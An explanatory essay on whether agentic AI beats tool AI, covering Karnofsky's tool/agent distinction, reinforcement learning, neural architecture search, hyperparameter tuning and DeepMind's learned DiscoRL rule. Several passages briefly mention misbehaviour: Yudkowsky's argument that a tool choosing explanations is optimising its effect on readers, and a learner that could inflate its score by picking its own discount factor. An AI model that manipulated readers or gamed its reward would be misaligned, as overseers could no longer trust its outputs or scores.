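# AI agents that design themselves and use external memory, software and the internet

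## Tool systems, agents and the choices an AI can make about itself

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses an action, carries it out, observes the result and chooses again. Examples include a robot controller and a language model that operates a web browser. A tool system (or tool AI) computes an answer or a recommendation, displays it and leaves every action to a person. Since about 2011, people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have debated whether tool systems could provide most of the benefits of agents with less risk.

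An agent can apply its skill at choosing to itself, by selecting the layout of its neural network, the settings of its training and the code that surrounds it. It can also choose what to write into long-term memory and which software, databases and websites to consult. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that such choices make agents more intelligent than tool systems, as well as more useful. This claim is hard to test because writers on the subject have used "tool", "agent" and "self-design" loosely.

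### Karnofsky's distinction

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the usual definition of tools and agents in May 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A reader reposted that part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both tools and agents first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably bring about and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, and so could always write a version that only displays the results.

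Karnofsky had sketched the same idea as a few lines of code a year earlier, in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program loops over all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed data set, and scores the outcome against the user's wishes. Its last line reports the best action. Tallinn asked whether adding a simple outer loop that queries the program and acts on its answers would make the whole system an agent. Karnofsky replied that it probably would, though not definitely. A few added lines may therefore turn a tool into an agent.

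Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, raised a different objection to the definition in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that displaying a plan is itself a choice. A chess computer that justified a move in full would print a tree of billions of move sequences, so a useful display has to select and simplify. A program that selects explanations by some criterion is already optimising its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval, since computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without it. I find the second point easy to accept and the first more troubling for Karnofsky, because it applies to exactly the powerful systems for which he proposed the tool design.

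### Google Maps as a test case

Karnofsky's usual example of a tool was Google Maps. As he described it, the program scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one, which the driver may follow, change or ignore. It does not act to maximise any quantity in the world and has no reason to trick anyone.

Branwen suspects that Maps is nonetheless an agent. It has something like a reward in its usage and advertising revenue. It has actions, because Google can show different versions of the service to random groups of users and keep whichever does best. It also has observations, because phones send it their locations. When drivers follow its directions, traffic changes, and the new location data affects the next directions. Branwen calls such a system a "secret agent" because engineers designed it as a tool but commercial use made it an agent. However,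 Branwen gives no record of the experiments on users and infers them from how Google generally works.

Advice from navigation services changes traffic. More than two billion people use Google Maps, according to WTOP News' *Google overhauls its Maps app, adding in more AI features* (2026). In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome while raising the share of drivers who follow a navigation service from zero to 100%. When every driver followed one in heavy traffic, the number of road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome. Universal use of Google Maps cut carbon dioxide emissions by roughly a fifth in Milan, but in Rome high adoption pushed emissions about 2% above the level without any navigation service.

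These simulations leave out half of Branwen's loop, the effect of traffic on the routing advice. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and did not respond to the simulated jams. *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020) includes this effect in a mathematical model, in which the density of traffic can start to oscillate when apps reroute each driver at the next junction in response to congestion. But a feedback loop alone does not make a system an agent, since thermostats have feedback loops and are not agents.

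Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a stricter criterion in *Discovering Agents*, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

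Google Maps is much like the thermostat. If drivers began to do the opposite of what the app displayed, the route-scoring program would receive new traffic figures but would score them by the same rule. Google's engineers would eventually change the rule, partly by retraining. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), for example, describes a method that inferred drivers' preferences from records of their trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Karnofsky is therefore right about the program, but Branwen's view is plausible for the program combined with the company that keeps revising it. Even then, learning what drivers prefer from their trip records is weak evidence for a hidden goal of advertising revenue.

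On 6 August 2026, *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) announced "agentic food ordering" for the conversational assistant in Google Maps. According to tbreak's *Google Maps now orders food, books hotels and finds event tickets*, the assistant finds restaurants, fills a cart through a delivery platform and hands the user over to pay. For hotels, according to Engadget's *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food*, it compares prices and checks availability, and the user clicks through to book. Filling a cart is an executed action by Karnofsky's definition, so Google Maps now works as an agent for most of an errand and as a tool when the user pays.

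### Reinforcement learning

Most of the self-directed choices in Branwen's essay rely on reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state *s*, its current situation, and picks an action *a*. The environment returns a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and its parameters θ (also called weights) are the numbers that training adjusts to maximize the expected total reward.

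Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, and the reward often comes from something without a usable formula, such as a game or a road network. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around both difficulties. The agent samples an action from its policy, receives a total reward *R*, and changes its parameters by

Δθ = α (*R* − *b*) ∇θ log πθ(*a* | *s*)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and *b* is a baseline, typically the average reward so far. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. The update therefore makes an action more probable if it turned out better than usual and less probable if it turned out worse.

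Suppose an agent chooses between a highway, which gives a reward of 10, and a back road, which gives 6. Its single parameter θ starts at 0, so the probability of choosing the highway, 1/(1 + e^−θ), starts at one half. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for the highway and −0.5 for the back road. With a baseline of 8 and a learning rate of 0.1, a trip on the highway changes θ by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = +0.1, and a trip on the back road changes it by 0.1 × (−2) × (−0.5) = +0.1. Either way, the probability of choosing the highway rises to about 52.5%. Without the baseline, the two changes would be +0.5 and −0.3, which also average +0.1 but vary far more.

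For any policy π, averaging *R*(*a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) over actions sampled from π gives the gradient of expected reward. This follows because expected reward is the sum over actions of π(*a* | *s*) times *R*(*a*), and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action does not change the average, because the probabilities sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero.

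The formula contains no derivative of the reward and no restriction on what an action is. An action can be a move in Go, a search query, a write to memory or the number of layers in a network, provided that the program samples the choice and a reward follows. The learning signal is noisy because one number is the only feedback on what may be a long sequence of choices, so learning can take a great many trials. Branwen concedes that "RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

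### The parts that an agent could change

A learning system has an architecture, hyperparameters and a learning rule as well as parameters. The architecture consists of the network's layers, their sizes and their connections. Hyperparameters are settings fixed outside ordinary training, such as the learning rate α above. The learning rule is the procedure, such as REINFORCE, that turns experience into changes to the parameters.

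An agent built on a language model has a further part, the scaffold, which is the software around the model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write such an agent as

A = (θ, Σ), with Σ = (p, m, T, g)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and Σ for the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts p, memory m, external tools T and control logic g, such as the code that decides which component runs next. A tool in this sense is a piece of software that the agent can run, for instance a search engine or a calculator, and has nothing to do with a tool system in Karnofsky's sense.

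Ren and colleagues distinguish θ and Σ from the temporary state of a task, such as a half-finished plan, which disappears when the task ends. Only a lasting change to θ or Σ counts as self-improvement. The ordinary theory of RL, in which a policy improves at a fixed decision problem, covers changes to θ but not changes to Σ, which alter the problem itself. For example, an agent that gains a calculator has an action it lacked before. Many experiments change only Σ and keep the model frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed. The notation has no separate letters for architecture, which determines which numbers θ contains, or for hyperparameters, which belong to the procedure that updates those numbers.

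### Branwen's levels of action

Branwen sorts the choices a neural network can make by where they occur, starting with those inside a single computation. A translation network with attention gives more weight to the source words that matter for the next word of the translation. A network with variable computing time also controls how long it computes on each input. Training has to penalise each extra round of computation, because a network trained only to minimise error would run for as long as it could.

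A controller can adjust the learning rate during training, which an engineer would otherwise schedule in advance. A program can also select its own training data by requesting the examples it would learn most from. Suppose an unknown threshold on the line from 0 to 1 separates two classes. Finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labelled points if they are chosen at random, but only about ten if the program always requests the label of the midpoint of the remaining interval. For a permitted error ε, the number of labels falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), although few real problems are this simple.

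The next kind of choice is network design. A program proposes an architecture, trains the resulting network, uses the network's accuracy as a reward and proposes another. The last kind is action in an outside environment. Branwen's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it reached positions that no human game contained.

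"Action" is used broadly here, perhaps too broadly. The usual form of attention varies smoothly with the parameters, so ordinary gradient training can optimize it without trial and error. A translation program with attention still displays a translation and stops, which makes it a tool system by Karnofsky's definition. He would even have allowed a tool to take some preset, safe actions to collect data. His definition depends on who carries out the final step, whereas Branwen counts learned choices anywhere in the system. A gain from attention or data selection is therefore evidence for agents over tools only if a tool system could not have had it too.

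### Three meanings of self-design

In the strict sense, self-design means that an agent chooses its own architecture, hyperparameters, learning rule or scaffold. Writers also use "self-design" or "self-improvement" for systems that design other systems. In neural architecture search, for example, a controller proposes architectures for a separate network and learns from that network's accuracy. The controller's own architecture stays fixed, so it does not gain the improvements of the networks it designs unless someone replaces it with one of them.

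Other systems adjust their own training. A model generates practice games, answers or judgements of its own work, and an optimisation procedure uses them to update its parameters, θ. Ren and colleagues describe this as indirect self-improvement, since the agent's behaviour shapes the data that determine its future parameters, but the model cannot change the learning rule. A system that also picks its own learning rate has slightly more control, because it chooses one of that rule's settings.

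In the most demanding sense of self-design, a system edits the program that does the editing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the change will raise its expected future reward. Language-model agents do something more modest when they revise their own prompts or control code. The revised prompts and code govern the next revision, but if the model is frozen, the same model proposes it.

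Even when a system writes its own edits, a person may still judge them. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as objects that it could rewrite and test. Ren and colleagues, citing a 1987 assessment by Schmidhuber, note that the program's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

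## Choosing a neural network's architecture

EURISKO needed a person to judge its new rules, but neural architecture search can work without one because a program can train each proposed network and measure its accuracy. Earlier researchers had mostly used evolutionary methods, which mutate networks and keep the best ones. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) instead used RL to train one neural network to design others.

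### How the controller works

The designing network, or controller, writes an architecture as a sequence of tokens, each picked from a short list. Zoph and Le first applied this method to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns. The controller picked the height, width and number of filters for each layer in turn. It was a recurrent network, so each choice served as an input to the next. Height and width could each be 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and a layer could have 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. That makes 64 settings per layer and about 10^27 possible 15-layer networks. The controller also chose skip connections, which feed the output of one layer directly into a much later one.

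The probability of a whole architecture is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The REINFORCE update therefore becomes

Δθ = α (*R* − *b*) Σt ∇θ log P(*a*t | *a*1, …, *a*t−1; θ)

where *a*t is the token at position *t* and *R* is the reward for the finished network. Every token gets the same credit or blame, whether or not it mattered. The controller can tell a good choice from a lucky one only by trying it in many networks.

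Each design, or child network, was trained on 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. The reward was the cube of the network's accuracy on 5,000 other photographs. Cubing widens the differences between good networks, so the gap between accuracies of 0.90 and 0.94 grows from 0.04 to about 0.10. The baseline *b* was a moving average of earlier accuracies.

Suppose the controller chooses between two architectures, A with an accuracy of 0.90 and B with 0.94, the reward is the plain accuracy, and the baseline is 0.92. The controller holds a score for each, *z*A and *z*B, and picks B with probability e^*z*B / (e^*z*A + e^*z*B). The scores start equal, so both probabilities are 0.5, and the gradient of log P(B) is +0.5 for *z*B and −0.5 for *z*A. If the controller samples B and the step size α is 10, *z*B rises by 10 × (0.94 − 0.92) × 0.5 = 0.1 and *z*A falls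 by 0.1. This single update raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 0.55.

Without the baseline, a single trial of A would raise *z*A by 10 × 0.90 × 0.5 = 4.5 and lower *z*B by the same amount. The controller would then pick A, the worse architecture, more than 99.9% of the time.

### Results and cost

The controller tried 12,800 architectures for CIFAR-10. With the simplest set of choices, it found a 15-layer network that misclassified 5.50% of the test images. When Zoph and Le added pooling layers, which shrink the image between stages, it found a 39-layer network with an error of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which increased the network from 7.1 million to 37.4 million parameters and cut the error to 3.65%. This manual change took the network past the best human design of a similar kind, which had an error of 3.74%. Another human design,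 which saved parameters with 1 × 1 filters in a way that Zoph and Le did not try, had an error of 3.46%.

The result was clearer on English text. Zoph and Le had the controller design a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at every word, to replace the widely used LSTM (long short-term memory) cell. A network using the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The cell also did better than an LSTM at predicting single characters, a task it wasn't designed for.

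Each of those rewards required training a network, and the CIFAR-10 search trained 800 networks at once. According to Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, that search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for 28 days, equivalent to about 61 years on a single GPU. Their own method reduced the problem by having the controller design only a small block of layers, while people decided how to stack copies of it. This search took four days on 500 faster GPUs. The best block gave an error of 2.40% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much bigger collection, a large network built from the same block classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design.

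*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced weight sharing, which reduced the computation far more. Zoph and Le had discarded each child network's parameters after measuring its accuracy. Pham and colleagues instead built one large network that contains every candidate. Each operation in it has one set of parameters, shared by all the candidates that include that operation. Their program, ENAS, alternates between two phases. It first trains the shared parameters on architectures that the controller samples. It then freezes them and trains the controller with REINFORCE, using accuracy on a small batch of validation images as the reward. At the end, it retrains only the best architecture from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, over 1,000 times fewer GPU-hours than before, and found a network with a CIFAR-10 error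 of 2.89%.

### The random-search objection

These results don't prove that the controller learned much about design. People had chosen the operations and the ways of connecting them, and perhaps almost any network built from those options would have been good. Zoph and Le found that their controller did clearly better than random search on the language task. But in the better-engineered search space of the 2017 study, Zoph and colleagues found random search only slightly worse than RL.

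In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) sampled architectures at random from the search space of DARTS, a leading method that adjusts architectures by gradient descent, and stopped training the weak ones early. On the Penn Treebank, their method evaluated more than 300 architectures in two GPU-days and reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with published figures of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. On CIFAR-10, its best run had an error of 2.85%, slightly below that of ENAS, but its average error of 3.03% was worse than the 2.76% of DARTS.

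Weight sharing doesn't justify using the controller either, because random search can use it too. When Li and Talwalkar trained the shared parameters on random architectures and then picked the best of a random sample, perplexity fell to 55.5 and the average CIFAR-10 error to 2.85%. Repeating this with other random seeds gave a perplexity of 56.5, a change larger than most of the differences between methods. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on architecture search from major conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

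*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, uses a rule of probability to explain why random search does so well in highly engineered spaces. If a program draws *k* architectures at random, the best ranks, on average, at about the top 1/*k* of the space. With a hundred draws, that is about the top 1%. Where most architectures are good, one in the top 1% is nearly as good as the best. Random search is likely to fail where good architectures are rare. If only one in a million is good, 500 draws have about a 0.05% chance of including one.

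*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists results for random search and REINFORCE on NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark with a small, hand-made search space. After 500 architectures, random search averaged 71.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. REINFORCE, an RL method, did somewhat better, averaging 71.7%. Neither method could have exceeded 73.5%, the accuracy of the best architecture in the space.

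Weight sharing may rank architectures wrongly because, as *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out, an architecture that must share its parameters with all the others cannot reach its best performance. On the CIFAR-10 part of NAS-Bench-201, ENAS and the original DARTS chose networks with only about 54% accuracy, against 93.7% for random search. Later weight-sharing methods came within 0.01 percentage points of the best possible result, so the problem can be fixed. But evaluating designs with less compute only helps a program find the best one in its search space, and it needs a wider space to find anything better.

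### Language models as designers

A language model can write an architecture as program code, so it is not limited to a fixed list of options. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), for example, describes a system that starts without an initial network or a hand-made search space. But most possible programs fail to run or define poor networks, so random search is hopeless and the designer's knowledge matters much more than it does with a fixed list.

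Researchers disagree about how much control the language model should have. Yoshimura and colleagues at Sony let an ordinary algorithm decide which part of a network to change and roughly how, and the language model only filled in the details. On CIFAR-100, their system reached 77.8% accuracy after 500 architectures, more than four points above the best network in NAS-Bench-201 under the same size limits. They also compared ways of dividing the work in a quick test with a single pass through the training images. The starting network scored 24.2%. Accuracy rose to 28.6% when the language model rewrote whole architectures as code, and to 40.8% with the full division of labour between the algorithm and the model.

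The model was Qwen3-8B, which is small, and a stronger one might plan better. Although the paper's title calls the model a tool, the complete system proposes, trains and selects networks without asking anyone, so it is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

Evidence from a stronger model came in July 2026, when Jeong, Kim and Kim published *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*. Their system, AgentNAS, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, and works in three phases:

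1. The model proposes networks together with a training recipe for each, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A program trains them briefly and reports the scores, and the model proposes more, up to 160 in all.
2. The model divides the best network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each slot.
3. A conventional evolutionary algorithm looks for the best combination of modules, again with up to 160 trials.

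AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from photographs to heart recordings and fluid flow. Its first-phase networks had already done so on ten. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process with ten random seeds on six tasks, and the later phases improved results by a statistically significant amount on three of them. Weaker language models also designed good networks in the first phase but sometimes failed to produce usable slots.

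Within the slots, random choice again did about as well as the evolutionary algorithm, with each winning on three of the six tasks. But the search space made a large difference. On CIFARTile, a task with tiled photographs, 160 random draws from the space the language model wrote gave an error of 11.3%. A thousand random draws from einspace, a broad space that people defined with a grammar of basic operations, gave 69.1%. The language model's main contribution, then, was to define a space in which good networks are common, a job that people did by hand for Zoph and Le.

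### How much of the gain comes from architecture

An agent that edits training code can improve a network without changing its architecture, for instance by lowering the learning rate. Jeong and colleagues therefore took the first network that the model proposed for each of six tasks and used 160 trials to change only its training recipe. They compared this with the first phase of AgentNAS, which used up to 160 trials to change both the recipe and the architecture. The last column below shows the share of the total improvement that came from also changing the architecture.

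| Task | First network | Recipe only | Architecture and recipe | Share due to architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy Flow (fluid flow) | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 82% |
| CIFARTile (tiled photographs) | 69.6% | 57.2% | 11.2% | 79% |
| Spherical (images on a sphere) | 77.3% | 68.4% | 45.1% | 72% |
| Chesseract (chess results) | 44.6% | 40.9% | 33.8% | 66% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 13.8% | 10.3% | 8.4% | 36% |
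| Language | 0.32% | 0.27% | 0.85% | none |

The figures are test errors, so lower is better. On Language, the first network had the lowest test error, but the search replaced it because another design scored better on the validation data.

These shares depend on how one measures them. In a second comparison, Jeong and colleagues retrained the final AgentNAS networks with einspace's training recipe. On Spherical, the einspace network had an error of 66.4%, while the AgentNAS network had an error of 58.8% with einspace's recipe and 38.7% with its own. Architecture accounts for 27% of AgentNAS's lead in this comparison, but for 72% of the gain in the table. A recipe that suits one architecture may not suit another, so no single percentage can separate the effect of the architecture from that of the recipe. Architecture explains about two thirds of the lead over einspace on CIFARTile and all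 of it on Chesseract.

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) used stricter controls in a study of small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It adapted autoresearch, a program in which a language model repeatedly edits a training script, to three kinds of data: English text, proteins, and drug-like molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters. One agent could change anything in the network or its training, and another could change only hyperparameters. A separate program drew architectures at random and kept the default hyperparameters. Each of the 3,106 experiments trained a network of about 8.6 million parameters for five minutes.

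On English text, the unmodified network needed 1.153 bits to encode each byte. The agent restricted to hyperparameters reduced this to 1.147, and the unrestricted agent reduced it to 1.123. Architecture therefore produced 81% of the gain, although the whole gain was under 3%. On molecules, the restricted agent did better, reaching 0.581 bits against the unrestricted agent's 0.586. Its gain was 151% of the unrestricted agent's, which makes architecture's contribution −51%. That negative contribution was not statistically significant, but the restricted agent also improved significantly faster during its search. On proteins, architecture produced 94% of the gain, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

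Wijaya suggests that the default transformer was already close to ideal for the short, regular strings of SMILES, so the agent wasted trials on changing it. Random search again did fairly well. On English text, the unrestricted agent's lead over random architectures was not significant, even though the agent could also tune hyperparameters. There were only three to five runs of each kind, and scores after five minutes of training correlated only moderately with scores after two hours (rank correlation 0.54).

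The agent's designs differed between the three kinds of data, but all 41 of its innovations also worked on the other kinds with a loss of less than 1%. Several, such as gated layers, were already standard in the research literature. The agent seems to have found generally useful improvements in a different order each time, rather than specialising for each kind of data.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports a much higher figure. It analysed 10,469 experiments that two language models, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Architecture explained 94% of the variance in the scores, but that is a share of the differences among experiments, not of the improvement. If half of the experiments used a terrible architecture and half a good one, architecture would explain nearly all of the variance, even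 if the agent had started with the good one and improved nothing. When Li sampled the same number of experiments from each architecture, the share fell to 50%.

"Architecture" also meant something narrower here than in the other studies. Instead of inventing new layouts, the agents mostly chose among six pretrained networks for extracting features from the video and five types of smaller network to interpret those features. The best combination used V-JEPA 2, which had been pretrained on video, and reached an average precision of 0.925 (a perfect score is 1). The best result with a large network pretrained on still images was 0.824. Among the experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of smaller network explained only 3.5% of the variance.

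Software bugs had silently altered about 8,975 of the experiments, in some cases by ignoring the settings the agents had chosen. The agents did not notice the bugs, and people had to find them. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925 across four repairs within three days, an increase almost as large as V-JEPA 2's advantage over still-image networks.

### Whether the controller designs itself

Zoph and Le's controller learned from its designs because every reward changed its parameters. Its own architecture stayed at two layers of 35 units, and people had set its learning rate. Most of its designs could not have replaced it, because they classified photographs and could not design architectures.

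The recurrent cell is an exception. The controller was an LSTM, and it designed a cell that outperformed the LSTM on text, so Zoph and Le could have rebuilt the controller with the new cell and run the search again. Instead, they tried the cell on translation, where it gave a small improvement. A rebuilt controller might not have designed better networks, because the reward measured only how well the cell predicted English words.

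The language models of 2026 are in a similar position. AgentNAS used Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing its weights, and the networks the model designed had to fit on a GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory. In Wijaya's study, the designer and the networks it designed were both transformers, so an improvement could in principle carry over from one to the other. But nobody has shown that changes that help a network of 8.6 million parameters would also help the model that proposed them.

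In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) had a language model write image-recognition networks, selected the best and most original ones, and trained the model on them. They repeated this for 22 cycles. The model produced 455 architectures that were absent from the original collection. Training on its own designs changed the model's parameters, but not its architecture or training procedure, which people had designed.

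In each of these cases, the search improves the child network, which classifies an image or predicts the next character and does nothing else. A tool system can use such a network as easily as an agent can. Architecture search would favour agents in particular only if the network being designed also did the designing and the reward measured how well it designs.

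## Tuning hyperparameters and learning rules

A network with a good architecture can still learn badly. If its learning rate is too low, training takes too long, and if the rate is too high, updates overshoot. Programs can take over this work from engineers. Some choose the settings before training starts, others change them during training, and a few replace the learning rule itself.

### Search from outside

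The simplest programs pick settings, train a network with them and measure only its final score. Random search draws the settings for each trial independently. It often beats a regular grid, because nine trials on a three-by-three grid test three values of each setting, while nine random draws test nine.

Random search ignores the results of earlier trials, whereas Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to them and uses it to pick the next trial. One common version, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), splits past trials into a good group, say the best quarter, and the rest. It estimates how common a setting *x* is among the good trials, *l*(*x*), and among the others, *g*(*x*), and tries settings for which *l*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) is high. If 60% of the good trials but only 20% of the others had a learning rate between 0.01 and 0.02, the ratio in that range is 3.

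In its basic form, TPE models each setting separately. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) can learn how settings interact. It draws trials from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean μ, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C. After each round of trials, it moves the mean towards the best ones and stretches the distribution in the directions where they lay. If large batches of data work well only with a high learning rate, CMA-ES will gradually raise the two together.

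All of these methods require a training run for each trial, and they normally keep the settings fixed during that run. But the best learning rate early in training is rarely the best one at the end.

### Population-based training

In 2017, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced population-based training, which changes settings while the networks learn. Several networks train in parallel, each with its own settings, and the program periodically compares their scores. It replaces the parameters and settings of a network near the bottom with those of one near the top. It then alters the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training.

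Suppose a network has one parameter *w* and the loss ½*w*², which is smallest at *w* = 0. The gradient is *w*, so each update multiplies *w* by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. Two copies start at *w* = 1, one with α = 0.1 and the other with α = 0.2. After one update, they are at 0.9 and 0.8. The first copy, which is further from 0, then takes the second's parameter value and learning rate, and raises the rate to 0.24. After the next update, it is at 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.608, closer to 0 than the second copy, which is at 0.64. If it had kept its own value and α = 0.1, it would have been at 0.81.

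The winning network has been trained with a sequence of learning rates that nobody chose in advance. Training the whole population takes about as long as training one network, but it uses as many processors as there are networks. The program also favors short-term improvement. Lowering the learning rate tends to improve a noisy score immediately, so the program may lower it too early, even if a higher rate would eventually have produced a better network.

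### Meta-gradients

Population-based training can only find out whether a higher learning rate helps by trying it. Meta-gradient methods instead use calculus to compute the slope of the network's later performance with respect to the learning rate, which shows whether raising it would help.

Take the same loss, ½*w*², with *w* = 1 and α = 0.1. One update gives *w*′ = 1 − α, so the new loss is ½(1 − α)². Its slope in α is −(1 − α) = −0.9, which means that a higher learning rate would have reduced the loss further. A step of size 0.1 against this slope changes the learning rate to

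α = 0.1 − 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.19

An update from *w* = 1 with the new rate reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.328, compared with 0.405 at the old rate. Repeating the calculation from the same starting point raises α to 0.271 and eventually towards 1, the rate that solves this problem in one update.

For any smooth loss *L*, the slope with respect to the learning rate is −∇*L*(*w*) · ∇*L*(*w*′), the negative dot product of the gradients before and after the update. The learning rate rises if the two gradients point the same way, because the update was too small, and falls if they point in opposite directions, because the update overshot.

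In 2018, Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver used meta-gradients to adjust reinforcement learning's discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A program could inflate its score by choosing a discount that makes the same rewards add up to more, so they scored each updated agent on new experience with a fixed discount.

Meta-gradients only work for settings that can vary smoothly, which excludes the number of layers. The program also has to store the updates it differentiates through, so it usually looks only a few updates ahead and is short-sighted in the same way as population-based training.

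### DiscoRL: learning the learning rule

The same calculus that tunes a learning rate, which is a single number, can tune every parameter of a neural network, so a network can replace the learning rule itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) learned a complete RL rule this way in toy environments. Agents using that rule then achieved non-trivial scores on Atari games, which were not used in learning the rule.

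DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, applied the idea to complex environments. It works as follows:

1. An agent outputs a policy π and two sets of predictions, *y* and *z*. Nobody specifies what the predictions should be about. The agent also makes some conventional predictions, such as the value of each action.
2. A second network, the meta-network, reads a short stretch of the agent's experience, including its outputs, its rewards and the ends of episodes. From this it produces targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ, which say what the agent should have output.
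3. The agent changes its parameters θ to reduce the loss D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, *y*) + D(ẑ, *z*), plus terms for the conventional predictions. D measures the distance between a target and an output.
4. Many agents learn at once, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. A meta-gradient then adjusts the meta-network so that its pupils earn more reward.
5. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

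If η stands for the meta-network's parameters and *J* for the agents' expected reward, the meta-gradient is

∇η *J* ≈ E[(∇η θ)(∇θ *J*)]

The first factor is how the rule affects the agent's parameters, and the second is how those parameters affect reward. The learning-rate example has the same form. *w*′ changes with α at a rate of −1, and the loss changes with *w*′ at a rate of 0.9, so the loss changes with α at a rate of their product, −0.9.

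The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its targets are useless at first. It processes experience from later steps to earlier ones, which lets the consequences of an action influence the target for that action. The predictions that emerged often spiked shortly before large rewards and contained information about how random the agent's future choices would be.

Oh and colleagues trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86. This is the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. No earlier rule designed by people had scored as high.

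But Disco57 had been developed on those same games, so its results on other games are a better test. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. A second version, Disco103, was developed on ProcGen and a set of 3D tasks as well as the Atari games. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It also reached human level in Crafter and came close to the best published result in Sokoban, two games that weren't used to develop either version.

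Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips, equivalent to about 14 years on a single core. People still designed the agent's architecture, the distance D and the procedure for computing meta-gradients.

### Outside tests of the learned rule

Google DeepMind released Disco103, so other researchers could try it under different conditions. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared it with DQN (deep Q-network), a human-designed RL method from 2015. With five agents per method, DQN had the higher average score on four of six small tasks, including a simulated moon landing, where it scored 188 to Disco103's 94. Disco103 scored higher on two Atari games, with more than twice DQN's score on one of them, Qbert.

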